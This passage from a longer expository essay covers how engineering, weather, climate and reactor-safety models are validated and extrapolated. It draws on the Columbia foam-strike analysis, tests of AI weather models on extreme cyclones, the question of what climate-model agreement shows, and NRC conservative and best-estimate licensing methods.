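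Engineers can predict beyond the tested conditions because a model embedded in a larger one has its own inputs, which may stay within the range already tested. A new building may have a shape and loads that nobody has tried, but the stress in its steel depends on local strain and temperature, which a laboratory can reproduce with a small sample. Similarly, a six-wheeled robot weighing 150 kg may be new, but if it puts 25 kg on each tyre and the engineer has tested that tyre at up to 30 kg, the load is within the tyre model's tested range.

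Often nobody can measure the quantity of interest beforehand. Suppose the robot will carry a crate that slides off if the robot slows at more than 5 m/s², and the engineer has measured only stopping distances. The real robot has the delayed brake, which slows it at 6.67 m/s². As Kennedy and O'Hagan's method would allow, she keeps her deceleration of 4 m/s² and adds a discrepancy that corrects every stopping distance. Because this corrects only the distances, she still expects the crate to stay on, but it slides off. To correct the deceleration in the same way, she would need measurements of it.

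Oliver and colleagues instead put the error term inside the embedded model, where the error arises. In simplified notation, the model becomes

R(u, τ) = 0, with τ = τ_m + ε

Here R is the reliable theory, u is the state of the system, τ_m is the embedded model and ε is its uncertain error. The modeller calculates both the measured quantity and the quantity of interest from the same u and τ, so measurements of the first can inform predictions of the second. If the engineer allows for an unknown delay in her brake model and tests stops from several speeds, she will find a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 6.67 m/s², and she will know to strap down the crate.

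But she has to suspect the brake first. Oliver and colleagues show how much depends on such knowledge with a simulated weight on a spring, slowed by a damper. The reliable theory is Newton's second law. The embedded models make the spring's force proportional to its stretch and the damper's force proportional to speed. In the simulated reality, the damper's fluid warms up as it works, which changes its resistance. The modeller has to predict the top speed of a mass of 5 units from noisy position measurements of masses of 1 and 2 units.

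A modeller who assumes constant damping gets a close fit to the data for the smaller mass, with an estimated stiffness of 2.95 against a true value of 3. The errors are small but still too large to be measurement noise. Several measurements have a plausibility of about one in a million or less, by the researchers' measure. The researchers reject the model for extrapolation because nobody can say how an unexplained error will change when the mass is 5.

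A modeller who knows that the model of the damper is doubtful, but not why, can let the damping vary randomly enough to cover the data. Oliver and colleagues would not extrapolate from such a model, even if it fits well, unless the modeller has also noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass should lose energy more slowly, so the damper's temperature should vary less, and a spread of damping values wide enough for a mass of 1 should be more than wide enough for a mass of 5. They tested this by calibrating separately on a mass of 2, and the spread fell from 0.041 to 0.023. The predicted range for the mass of 5 then included the true top speed.

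The equations and measurements are the same whether or not the modeller has noticed the heat, so it is a testable explanation of the error that justifies the extrapolation. The example is favourable because the explanation was correct, and two masses are weak evidence for a trend. Oliver and colleagues also admit that their method can't detect a phenomenon nobody has thought of if it affects the prediction but not the tests, so an engineer who had never considered wet floors would get no warning.

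### Choosing a test that resembles the prediction

Oliver and colleagues check the relevance of the tests after the modeller has done them, whereas Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues choose experiments in which the model responds to its inputs much as it will in the prediction. They use an example to show what can happen when experiments are not chosen this way. They wanted to predict how high a 50 g ball, 1 cm across, would rise when launched at 100 m/s. Their model assumed that air resistance was proportional to speed, but in the more detailed model that stood in for reality, resistance rose more steeply with speed. The imagined laboratory could launch only balls that weighed at least 1 kg and were at least 5 cm across.

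Engineers commonly match the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of a flow with its viscosity. A 2.5 kg ball, 5 cm across and launched at 20 m/s, has the same initial Reynolds number as the small one. The model's error in that test was almost certainly less than half a metre, so it would probably have passed, but its error in the intended prediction was 80 to 110 m. Air resistance hardly affects a heavy, slow ball, so the test did not check the faulty part of the model. Using their own method, the researchers chose a 1 kg ball, 10 cm across and launched at about 100 m/s. The model's prediction of its height was off by roughly 300 m, so the model would have failed.

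The method calculates these responses with the model under test. It worked here because the model included air resistance, though in the wrong form. If the model had left it out, the calculation could not have favoured tests in which air resistance matters. The researchers do not claim that a test chosen this way will always lead to the right verdict.

### Crater and the foam strike on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the seven astronauts were in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the shuttle could survive re-entry. They used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. For a given debris material and a given tile, the formula in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reduces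 to

p ∝ (L/d)^0.45 × d × (V − V*)^(2/3)

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, V is its speed at right angles to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. If everything else stays the same, tripling both the length and diameter of the debris triples the depth.

Engineers had checked Crater against test pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The board estimated the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest test piece. The foam's speed, density and length-to-diameter ratio were within Crater's limits, but its diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2.

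Parker, Chao and colleagues at Boeing (2003) used an even larger estimate of the foam's volume, 1,920 cubic inches, in *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*. For one location, Crater predicted a depth of 4.7 inches in a tile 2.6 to 2.8 inches thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. They acknowledged in their slides that the flight was "significantly outside of test database". They also extrapolated one of the inputs, V*. In tests, it had fallen from 542 to 208 feet per second as the pieces grew from 0.11 to 3 cubic inches, and they assumed 33 feet per second for the foam. Doubling that figure reduced one predicted depth from 3.4 to 2.5 inches.

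The engineers discounted Crater's result for two reasons. In the tests with small pieces, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so they considered it conservative. It also left out the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Knowledge of a real feature like this layer can support an extrapolation, though nobody had tested the layer against such a large piece of foam. The argument from conservatism was weaker because it assumed that Crater would also overpredict damage from debris hundreds of times larger than any in the tests. The board notes that Crater's precision outside its limits was unknown. The engineers had no good basis for assuming that the wing wouldn't burn through, even though Crater's alarming result did not establish that it would.

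The engineers treated the front edge of the wing in a similar way. It was made of carbon panels, and they had a separate formula for these, calibrated with small pieces of ice. For an impact at 20 degrees, the formula predicted a penetration depth of 0.28 inches, more than the panel's thickness of 0.233 inches. The engineers reasoned that foam is softer than ice and concluded that foam impacts at angles of up to 21 degrees were not a problem.

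The engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. At a briefing on 24 January, the engineers stressed the uncertainties, including the size of the debris compared with Crater's test pieces, but concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. Some attendees believed managers paid more attention to that conclusion than to the uncertainties.

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing everyone on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam had breached the front edge of the wing near panel 8. The journalist Warwick reported that in a test that July, a 0.76 kg piece of foam fired at 237 m/s punched a hole 40 cm across in such a panel. In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the board also judged Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for evaluating debris damage.

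The board also examined the devices that catch the broken bolts when the booster rockets separate. NASA had certified them by extrapolating from 24-year-old tests of a different design. Every device investigators tested failed well below the expected load. One failed at 44,000 pounds, less than the 46,000 a bolt can exert. Poor welds may explain part of the shortfall. The board thought the devices were unlikely to have contributed to the accident.

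### Weather models that learn from data

The form of Crater was at least based on ideas about impacts. Many AI weather models learn to forecast from decades of past weather data and don't solve the equations of air motion, so they lack the reliable theory that Oliver and colleagues depend on. Researchers have tested how such models forecast storms stronger than any in their training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-point scale, from the training data. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. All were about equally accurate for global weather, but the version trained without the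 strongest storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, so checking global accuracy alone would have missed the failure.

Versions of FourCastNet trained without the strong storms from a single ocean basin still showed some skill there, so the model could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. In a later study of Dubai's rainfall in April 2024, Sun and colleagues found that another model, GraphCast, forecast the event eight days ahead, although the rainfall was twice as heavy as anything in the training data for that region. They attribute this to comparable storms in the training data from other parts of the world. The limits of a learned model's validation domain therefore depend on which events the model can treat as similar.

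Models can also predict events poorly when their behaviour, rather than their strength, is unusual. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but it did poorly on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

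Newer models do better on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based forecast by a larger percentage near cyclones than across the globe. The score used compares predicted distributions with outcomes, much as the area metric does. This result is good evidence of the models' skill on similar storms, but it does not answer the question Sun and colleagues asked, because the training data still included strong storms. The two models also produced storm intensities distributed much like those in the reconstruction of past weather they had learned from, even after further training on a different data set.

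### Model-land and the value of a record

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith (2019) warn in *Escape from model-land* against treating what happens in a model as if it had happened in the world. Suppose the engineer runs 10,000 simulations at 4 m/s and the robot stops in time in 99% of them. That figure estimates the real robot's chance of stopping safely only if v²/(2a), which every run uses, still holds at that speed. Running more simulations would make the figure more precise but wouldn't correct any error in the equation.

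Thompson and Smith recognise that a track record can justify trust in a model's predictions when the task resembles weather forecasting. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns the outcome. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance, people can trust her next 70% forecast whether or not they trust her equations. AI weather models can earn trust in the same way, even though nobody can point to a physical law inside them. Where outcomes arrive too late or too rarely to build such a record, as in long-term climate projection, Thompson and Smith propose that experts judge how far the model might mislead.

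A forecasting record covers only the kinds of event in it, so thousands of good forecasts of ordinary weather are little evidence of how well a model will predict the strongest storms, as the FourCastNet experiment demonstrated. To claim with 95% confidence that a model badly misses fewer than 5% of Category 5 storms, a forecaster would need it to predict 59 in a row without a bad miss, just as the engineer needed 59 good stops. About five such storms occur worldwide each year, so testing the same model on 59 new ones would take about twelve years. Testing a new model on old storms avoids the wait, if its developers kept those storms out of the training data.

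## What agreement among climate models shows

Nobody can check a projection of temperatures in the 2090s until then, long after governments have had to decide about emissions and sea walls. Projections for the next few years are also hard to test, because natural fluctuations can hide or exaggerate the effect of greenhouse gases for a decade or so. Projections of large further warming concern conditions that nobody has measured, so they lie outside any validation domain.

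Climate scientists therefore rely on other evidence. Their models calculate the movement of air and water from well-established laws of physics. But a model's grid cells are typically 100 to 300 km wide (Lloyd 2014, *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*). Clouds are much smaller, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas called parameterisations, which are less reliable than the laws of motion.

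Modellers can also compare their results with reconstructions of past climates, such as ice ages, based on indirect evidence, and with recorded temperatures. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, points out that reliable global observations cover only about the last century, which is a short time for the climate. Modellers may also have tuned their parameters with these observations in mind and, if so, a good match is partly a result of the tuning. Old projections are a better test, because nobody could have tuned a model in 1975 to match the temperatures of 2010.

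### The record of old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for old projections of global average temperature that included the carbon dioxide levels they assumed. They found 14 in 11 papers published from 1970 to 1993, and added one from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. They compared each projection with temperatures measured from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended, if that was sooner. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

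Ten of the 17 projections passed. Four had too much warming and three too little. But a projection depends on assumed emissions as well as on a model, and no climate model can foresee economic growth or government policy. The researchers therefore also compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 W/m², so they calculated

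implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

Judged by warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than actual forcing, so its warming per unit of forcing was only about 21% too high (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

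Consistency is easy to achieve when the uncertainty is large, so the researchers also gave each projection a skill score. The score is 1 for a perfect projection and 0 for one that does no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 on both measures. But for the IPCC's 2001 projection, the score for warming per unit of forcing could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98, so its consistency is weak evidence of skill.

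Some early successes came from errors that cancelled. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them warm too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and their projected temperatures were about right. The 17 projections are also not all independent tests, since five came from two papers by Hansen's group.

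Even so, the record is good evidence that models can predict global average temperature a few decades ahead. The earliest projections are the most impressive because scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades, so they could not have predicted warming by extending the recent trend. The study did not examine rainfall or the climate of individual regions, so the record is not evidence that models can predict those.

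### Where the uncertainty comes from

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) divides the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. Internal variability is the climate's natural fluctuation, which would occur even if nothing disturbed the planet's energy balance. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions. Model uncertainty is the disagreement between models given the same emissions, and it captures model-form uncertainty only to the extent that the models differ.

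They used 15 models and three emissions scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to each simulation. The scatter around the curves gave the variance due to internal variability, I. The variance between the curves of different models gave M, and the variance between the average results for different scenarios gave S. The total is

T = M + I + S

For the coming decade, internal variability made up 40 to 60% of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest part almost everywhere. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty was the largest part over much of the globe, though not at high latitudes, where models differ most.

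*Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) repeated the calculation with newer models. CMIP5 and CMIP6 are the fifth and sixth phases of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments and share the results. The table shows the shares for local temperature, averaged over the globe. The shares for internal variability are what remains after subtracting the other two.

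| Decade | Internal variability (CMIP5, CMIP6) | Models (CMIP5, CMIP6) | Scenarios (CMIP5, CMIP6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 55%, 58% | 14%, 40% | 31%, 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9%, 9% | 26%, 65% | 65%, 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 2%, 1% | 24%, 45% | 74%, 54% |

The two phases differ partly because CMIP6 included models that respond more strongly to greenhouse gases. The CMIP5 scenarios also start to diverge in 2005, while the CMIP6 scenarios diverge only after 2014, so the CMIP5 scenarios have had longer to move apart by any given date. The shares therefore depend on which models and scenarios people chose, and a larger share for models does not necessarily mean that scientists know less about the climate.

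The method can also count natural fluctuations as disagreement between models. Lehner and colleagues tested it on seven models that modelling centres had each run between 16 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. They treated each model's runs as if they came from different models, so the correct value of M was zero. The method incorrectly assigned up to 20% of the total uncertainty to models for global temperature, and up to 50% for the British Isles.

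Internal variability also makes regional projections hard to test. It accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty in projected winter precipitation near Seattle, even at the end of the century. A model could be right about the effect of greenhouse gases there and still wrongly predict the precipitation in a particular decade.

### Many models with shared errors

An ensemble is a collection of models run on the same problem. A CMIP ensemble consists of whatever models the modelling centres submit, and nobody chose them to cover the range of plausible models. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that they relied on such an "ensemble of opportunity", and that it did not appear to cover the full range of models compatible with observations.

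The models are not independent either. Centres build new models from old ones, and some submit several variants of the same model. Suppose that n models have errors that average zero over the long run, each with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) ρσ²

As n grows, the first term vanishes and the variance approaches ρσ², not zero. If σ is 1 °C and the errors are independent, the average of 40 models is typically off by about 0.16 °C. With a correlation of 0.25, it is off by about 0.52 °C, and adding more similar models could not bring that below 0.5 °C. The average of the 40 models is then less accurate than the average of four independent ones. Real ensembles seem to do better. Parker cites studies that put the effective number of models at perhaps a dozen.

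A shared error moves every model in the same direction, so the spread of the results does not reveal it. With a correlation of 0.8, the models would typically lie within about 0.45 °C of their average, but that average would typically be wrong by 0.9 °C. Close agreement can therefore mean that the models are all accurate or that they all have the same error.

For this reason, the spread is not a probability distribution for the future climate. The IPCC usually fits a normal distribution to the models' results and takes the range that contains the central 90%. It then claims only that the true change is "likely" to fall in that range, and it defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. In its fifth report, this procedure gave a likely warming of 1.4 to 3.1 °C by the end of the century under one moderate scenario.

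Parker notes that one could ask why the IPCC downgrades the probability by one category instead of two. Some philosophers would claim only that nobody can rule out warming within the models' range, but critics reply that this gives decision makers little help and understates what scientists know. The IPCC's compromise at least allows for errors the models share, though scientists have to judge how large the allowance should be because they cannot derive it from the ensemble.

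### When agreement supports a conclusion

Lloyd cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles whose authors drew confidence from agreement between models. In 2011 Parker argued in *When Climate Models Agree* that such confidence often lacks a basis. Agreement among today's models on an interesting claim about the future climate does not show that the claim is likely to be true, or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it. The models leave out some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way, so when one is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too.

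In a later book, Parker explains the problem using Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors answering a yes-or-no question are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. With eleven jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and a larger jury would do even worse.

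A small bias common to many models could make them more likely to be wrong than right on some yes-or-no questions, especially when the true change is close to the threshold between the two answers. In its sixth report, the IPCC marked places on its maps where at least 80% of models agreed on the direction of a change and at least 66% showed a change large enough to stand out from internal variability. It did not claim that the changes in those places were more likely to be real.

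Parker thinks agreement can be evidence about how reliable the models are. Suppose models are nearly unanimous on hundreds of similar questions, such as whether summer rainfall will decrease at each of many places. Models that were right only about half the time would rarely agree this much unless their errors were closely linked, so these models must be either very reliable or very unreliable. If scientists have good reason to rule out that they are very unreliable, they can trust the majority answer. Parker doubts that this argument will settle many new questions soon, because strong agreement is mostly on questions that theory and observation had already settled, such as whether most places will warm.

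In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier replies that agreement can be strong evidence on a yes-or-no question even when models share errors. In his example, ten models all put climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) within a given range. Each model is 1.5 times as likely to do so when the true value is in the range as when it is outside. If the models were independent, their combined evidence would favour the range by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Dethier then divides by five to allow for shared error, leaving about 12 to 1. This would raise an initial probability of 50% that the true value is in the range to about 92%.

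The result depends on that factor of five, which Dethier admits is arbitrary. It makes the ten models equivalent to about six independent ones. If they were exact copies, the right factor would be 38, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1, and the probability would rise from 50% to just 60%. With a dozen effectively independent models, though, Dethier's conclusion would hold comfortably, provided each model does at least somewhat better than chance. Dethier thinks scientists test these models so thoroughly that they would have noticed if one did worse than chance. Parker answers that for many questions about the distant future, nobody knows how reliable the models are.

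Dethier accepts that agreement among models gives no reason to prefer a narrower range of estimates over a wider one when every model falls within both. For example, if every model puts climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, every model also puts it between 1 and 5 °C. Scientists mostly want to know how much the planet will warm, and for that they need to use the distribution of the models' results.

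Lloyd defends a different inference, from the models' success in reproducing the past to the cause of that success. Fourteen models that included greenhouse gases reproduced the warming of the late twentieth century. They represented clouds, oceans and ice differently, with some evidence for each approach, but shared a "causal core", the absorption and emission of energy by greenhouse gases. Lloyd concludes that their common success supports that core as an explanation of the warming. An explanation need not allow good predictions. In Lloyd's example, exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, but most people exposed to it do not fall ill.

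Parker's doubts about projections therefore do not contradict Lloyd's claim about past warming. *Robustness of Climate Models* (2022) likewise argues that the two discuss different notions of robustness, and that confidence in projections should come from confidence in the models.

Agreement between successive generations of models can also rule out particular errors. If modellers correct known faults, add missing processes and use a finer grid, and the projected warming hardly changes, those faults were probably not responsible for the earlier result. But modellers cannot use this agreement to judge the effect of a process that both generations left out.

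### Models that warmed too fast

The new CMIP6 models did not agree with the previous generation. For decades, scientists had put the likely range of climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Ten CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 5 °C, and they appeared just as a comprehensive review of other evidence confirmed that values above 4.5 °C were unlikely. Yet these "hot" models performed well on the usual tests, which average a model's errors over many variables and long periods, and researchers considered them better than their predecessors.

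Some researchers then devised a more specific test, comparing the models with the warming observed from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases were rising quickly but other influences on global temperature changed much less. Many of the hot models had warmed too fast. The researchers had a physical reason for choosing that period and could apply the same test to every model. This matters because they looked for a test after finding the projections implausible, which might seem like choosing a test to get the desired answer.

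In its sixth report, published in 2021, the IPCC narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4 °C, using physical understanding, observed warming and past climates instead of taking the range from the models. It also departed from "model democracy", its usual practice of giving every model equal weight, when projecting global temperature. It averaged the ranges from three studies that had given poorly performing models less weight or none, then averaged the result with the range from a much simpler model whose settings matched observations. For the highest emissions scenario, this gave a warming of 2.4 to 4.8 °C between 1995–2014 and the end of the century. The IPCC called this range "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%.

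The IPCC kept weighting models equally for most other quantities, for which it had no comparably reliable method. Parker observes that equal weighting is also politically convenient, because the IPCC doesn't have to call any country's main model inferior.

Weighting can reflect both performance and independence. If one centre submits three nearly identical models, an analyst might give each a third of a vote. For performance, Lehner and colleagues use a formula that Hawkins and Sutton had proposed:

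w = 1 / (x_obs + |x_m − x_obs|)

Here x_obs is the observed warming trend and x_m is the model's. If the observed trend is 0.2 °C per decade, a model that matches it exactly gets a weight of 5. The formula is lenient, since a model that warms twice as fast still gets half that weight, 2.5. Even so, using it brought the CMIP5 and CMIP6 projections closer together. Lehner and colleagues say that how severely to penalise a model remains an open question.

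The recent warming trend is an example of an emergent constraint, a measurable feature of the present climate that is related, across many models, to a future change. Scientists find the relationship by comparing models, measure the feature in the real world, and give less weight to models whose simulations don't match the measurement. They should also have a physical reason to expect the same processes to control both the feature and the future change.

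The relationship may hold in the models but not in the world. Suppose 30 engineers use the equation v²/(2a) for the warehouse robot, each with a different deceleration. In every model, the stopping distance from 4 m/s is exactly four times the distance from 2 m/s, so the correlation is perfect. The engineers then measure 0.5 m at 2 m/s. This constraint removes all the disagreement between their models, and they all predict 2 m at 4 m/s. But if the real robot has the delayed brake from the earlier example, the models still share an error, because the robot stops in 1.6 m.

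A relationship can also change from one generation of models to the next. Lehner and colleagues report that the correlation between a model's warming from 1981 to 2014 and its warming from 1981 to 2100 was 0.53 in CMIP5 and 0.79 in CMIP6. The recent trend accounted for about 28% of the variance in warming to 2100 in CMIP5 and 62% in CMIP6. Some of the correlation is automatic, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The trend is useful evidence against models that warm much too fast, but the modest CMIP5 correlation is a reason not to use it alone to narrow the range of projected warming.

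### Regional trends and the seventh comparison

A model can match the global trend and still simulate warming in the wrong places. The eastern tropical Pacific, for example, has warmed less since about 1980 than most models simulate. Scientists can test whether internal variability explains the difference by running one model many times. If none of 100 runs reproduces the observed trend, internal variability probably doesn't explain it, at least as that model represents it. But models differ widely in how much they fluctuate, so another model might reproduce the trend. Lehner and colleagues found that internal variability accounts for about 40 to 80% of the uncertainty in Sahel monsoon rainfall in the first half of this century, depending on the model.

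Patterns of sea-surface warming are among the main research questions for CMIP7, the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they expected more than 30 modelling centres to take part and the first data to appear that summer. CMIP had recommended that centres publish more widely by the end of the year, in time for the next IPCC report. The simulations of the past now run to the end of 2021 instead of 2014, which gives researchers seven more years of observations to compare them with. Centres must also document their models in a standard form, which could make shared components easier to trace.

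Other changes will make it harder to compare the spread of CMIP7 projections with that of CMIP6. The CMIP7 scenarios cover a narrower range of emissions, because their designers now consider the highest CMIP6 emissions implausible. Scenario uncertainty may therefore shrink even if the models have not improved. Many models will also calculate the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air from emissions, whereas earlier models usually used a prescribed concentration. Differences in how the new models represent forests, soils and oceans will then add to the spread in temperature. If that spread is wider than in CMIP6, it may be because CMIP6 left out this uncertainty.

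## Conservative and best-estimate analysis in reactor licensing

Reactor regulators depend on models, much as climate scientists do, because nobody will break the largest pipe in a working nuclear reactor to find out whether the fuel survives. But regulators have to grant or refuse a licence, so they can't just report a range. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts as evidence either a conservative analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, or a best-estimate analysis, which aims for a realistic result and then allows for its uncertainty.

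### The limits a reactor must meet

In an ordinary power reactor, water carries heat away from uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes, called cladding. If a pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so an emergency system has to deliver more water before the cladding fails.

A US regulation known as 10 CFR 50.46 sets five criteria for the calculated accident. According to the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text:

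- The cladding must get no hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).
- Oxidation must consume no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The cladding's reaction with water or steam must produce no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the metal around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- Afterwards, the core must stay acceptably cool for as long as its radioactivity requires.

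Meeting the first two limits helps meet the fourth. Hot cladding reacts with steam and becomes brittle. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, warns that brittle cladding could shatter and release much of the fuel inside.

Applicants have to calculate enough pipe breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be sure of including the worst. The largest is a complete break of the biggest pipe, with water pouring out of both ends. Applicants use an "evaluation model" for these calculations. The regulation defines this as the computer programs together with the assumptions, the input values and the procedure for handling the results, so the NRC judges all of these and not only the programs.

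### Prescribed pessimism

When the regulation came into force in 1974, applicants had to follow Appendix K. According to an NRC document on decay heat, Appendix K has about 40 required and acceptable features. They cover, among other things, the heat already stored in the fuel, the remaining fission, radioactive decay and the reaction of metal with water.

Some of the pessimism comes from multiplying inputs by a fixed factor. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* requires the analyst to take the decay heat of fission products from a 1971 draft standard and add 20%. The analyst also had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, in case the instruments read low. NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) relaxed the 102% requirement by letting operators justify a smaller margin.

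Prescribed assumptions are convenient for a regulator, who can check that the applicant followed them without having to settle how uncertain each one is. But the result doesn't show what would happen in an accident. In *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, a study of a Combustion Engineering reactor, Kessler and Fader (1977) considered the licensing model unsuitable for predicting the actual course of an accident, and nobody had measured how conservative it was. They relaxed selected assumptions in the same programs to get a more realistic result.

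An unknown margin is a problem whether it is large or small. If it is very large, the operator may be running the plant at lower power than necessary, or spending money on equipment that adds little safety. If it is small, a mistake elsewhere in the calculation could use it up without anyone noticing.

### How pessimistic inputs can give an optimistic result

Making every input worse guarantees a worse result only if the result steadily worsens as each input worsens. Safety systems often break this pattern because they start when conditions reach a threshold.

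Suppose the warehouse robot has an emergency brake, which engages after 0.1 s if the robot is slowing at less than 2 m/s². It then slows the robot at 5 m/s². On a certain floor the ordinary brake delivers 2.2 m/s², but the engineer assumes 1.5 m/s² to be safe. In her calculation the emergency brake engages, and the robot stops from 2 m/s in about 0.53 m, short of the obstacle at 0.8 m. On the real floor the emergency brake never engages, so the robot needs 0.91 m to stop and hits the obstacle.

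Reactors have similar thresholds. Some emergency systems can inject water only once the pressure has fallen far enough. A larger break drains water faster but also lowers the pressure faster, so a medium-sized break can be worse for the fuel. This is one reason analysts calculate many break sizes, but doing so doesn't reveal the worst values of the other inputs. A combination of pessimistic values may describe an impossible accident and miss a worse one that could happen.

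### Making the case for a realistic calculation

In September 1988 the NRC changed the regulation to allow realistic calculations, citing the considerable research done since the 1974 rule (NRC, 1988). Applicants who choose this option have to compare their model with relevant experiments, estimate the uncertainty in the model and its inputs, and show "a high level of probability" that the accident would stay within the limits. In its guidance, the NRC accepts 95% as high enough. Applicants can still use Appendix K instead.

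Researchers sponsored by the NRC then developed a method that applicants could use to support such a claim. They published it in 1989 as code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU) and demonstrated it on a large pipe break.

The analysts first choose one accident and one type of plant. This fixes the quantity of interest, usually the highest cladding temperature. They then list the physical phenomena involved and have experts rank each by its influence on that quantity. The ranking changes as the accident proceeds. While water is rushing out of the break, the flow through the break matters a great deal. Later, when emergency water rises through the core, heat transfer from the hot rods to a mixture of steam and droplets matters more. Analysts can't study every phenomenon equally well, so they concentrate on those ranked highest.

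Such a ranking depends on which phenomena the experts think of. The NRC recently used one to study fuel that breaks into fragments and escapes through burst cladding, a concern for fuel that has spent longer in the reactor. According to the NRC, the expert panel worried that fragments could settle on the grids that hold the rods apart, heat the cladding from outside as well as inside, and melt it. The panel believed that fairly simple calculations could bound the main consequences, but nobody has yet developed the models and tests for a detailed analysis.

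Next, the analysts freeze the code, so that later changes can't invalidate the evidence, and check that it contains equations for the highly ranked phenomena. They then compare its predictions with the results of two kinds of experiment. Separate-effects tests isolate one phenomenon, such as the cooling of a bundle of electrically heated rods. Integral tests reproduce a whole accident in a scaled-down replica of a plant. As far as possible, the analysts divide the test rig and the real plant into cells in the same way, so that the errors they measure include the numerical error from that grid, much as the engineer could report how well her program predicted with steps of 0.1 s.

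Scaling is the hardest part to judge, because most rigs are far smaller than a reactor. If a rig has the full height of the plant but 1/49 of its volume, a vessel or pipe of the same shape is 1/7 as wide and has seven times as much wall area per litre of water. Hot metal therefore gives the water proportionally more heat than it would in the plant, and a code may match the rig partly because it models this heat correctly. Shortening the rig to correct this would change the pressure at the bottom and the time water takes to fall. No small rig can preserve every ratio, so analysts look for a trend in the code's errors across rigs of different sizes. If the errors grow with size, they have to add an allowance for the full plant.

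Finally, the analysts give each important input a range or a probability distribution and use the code to calculate how uncertain the result is. Testing every combination of seven inputs at three values each would take 3⁷, or 2,187, runs. The 1989 demonstration avoided this by fitting a simple formula to fewer runs and sampling from the formula instead.

In 2005 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.203, which extended this approach to other accidents. CSAU began with an existing code, whereas the guide also covers building one. Developers first write down what the model has to calculate and how accurately, then assemble the experiments, build the model, and judge whether it is adequate. They assess it from the bottom up, by checking where each formula came from and whether it holds at the plant's scale, and from the top down, by testing how the assembled model performs. If the model is inadequate,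 they go back to an earlier step.

### Why analysts run the code 59 times

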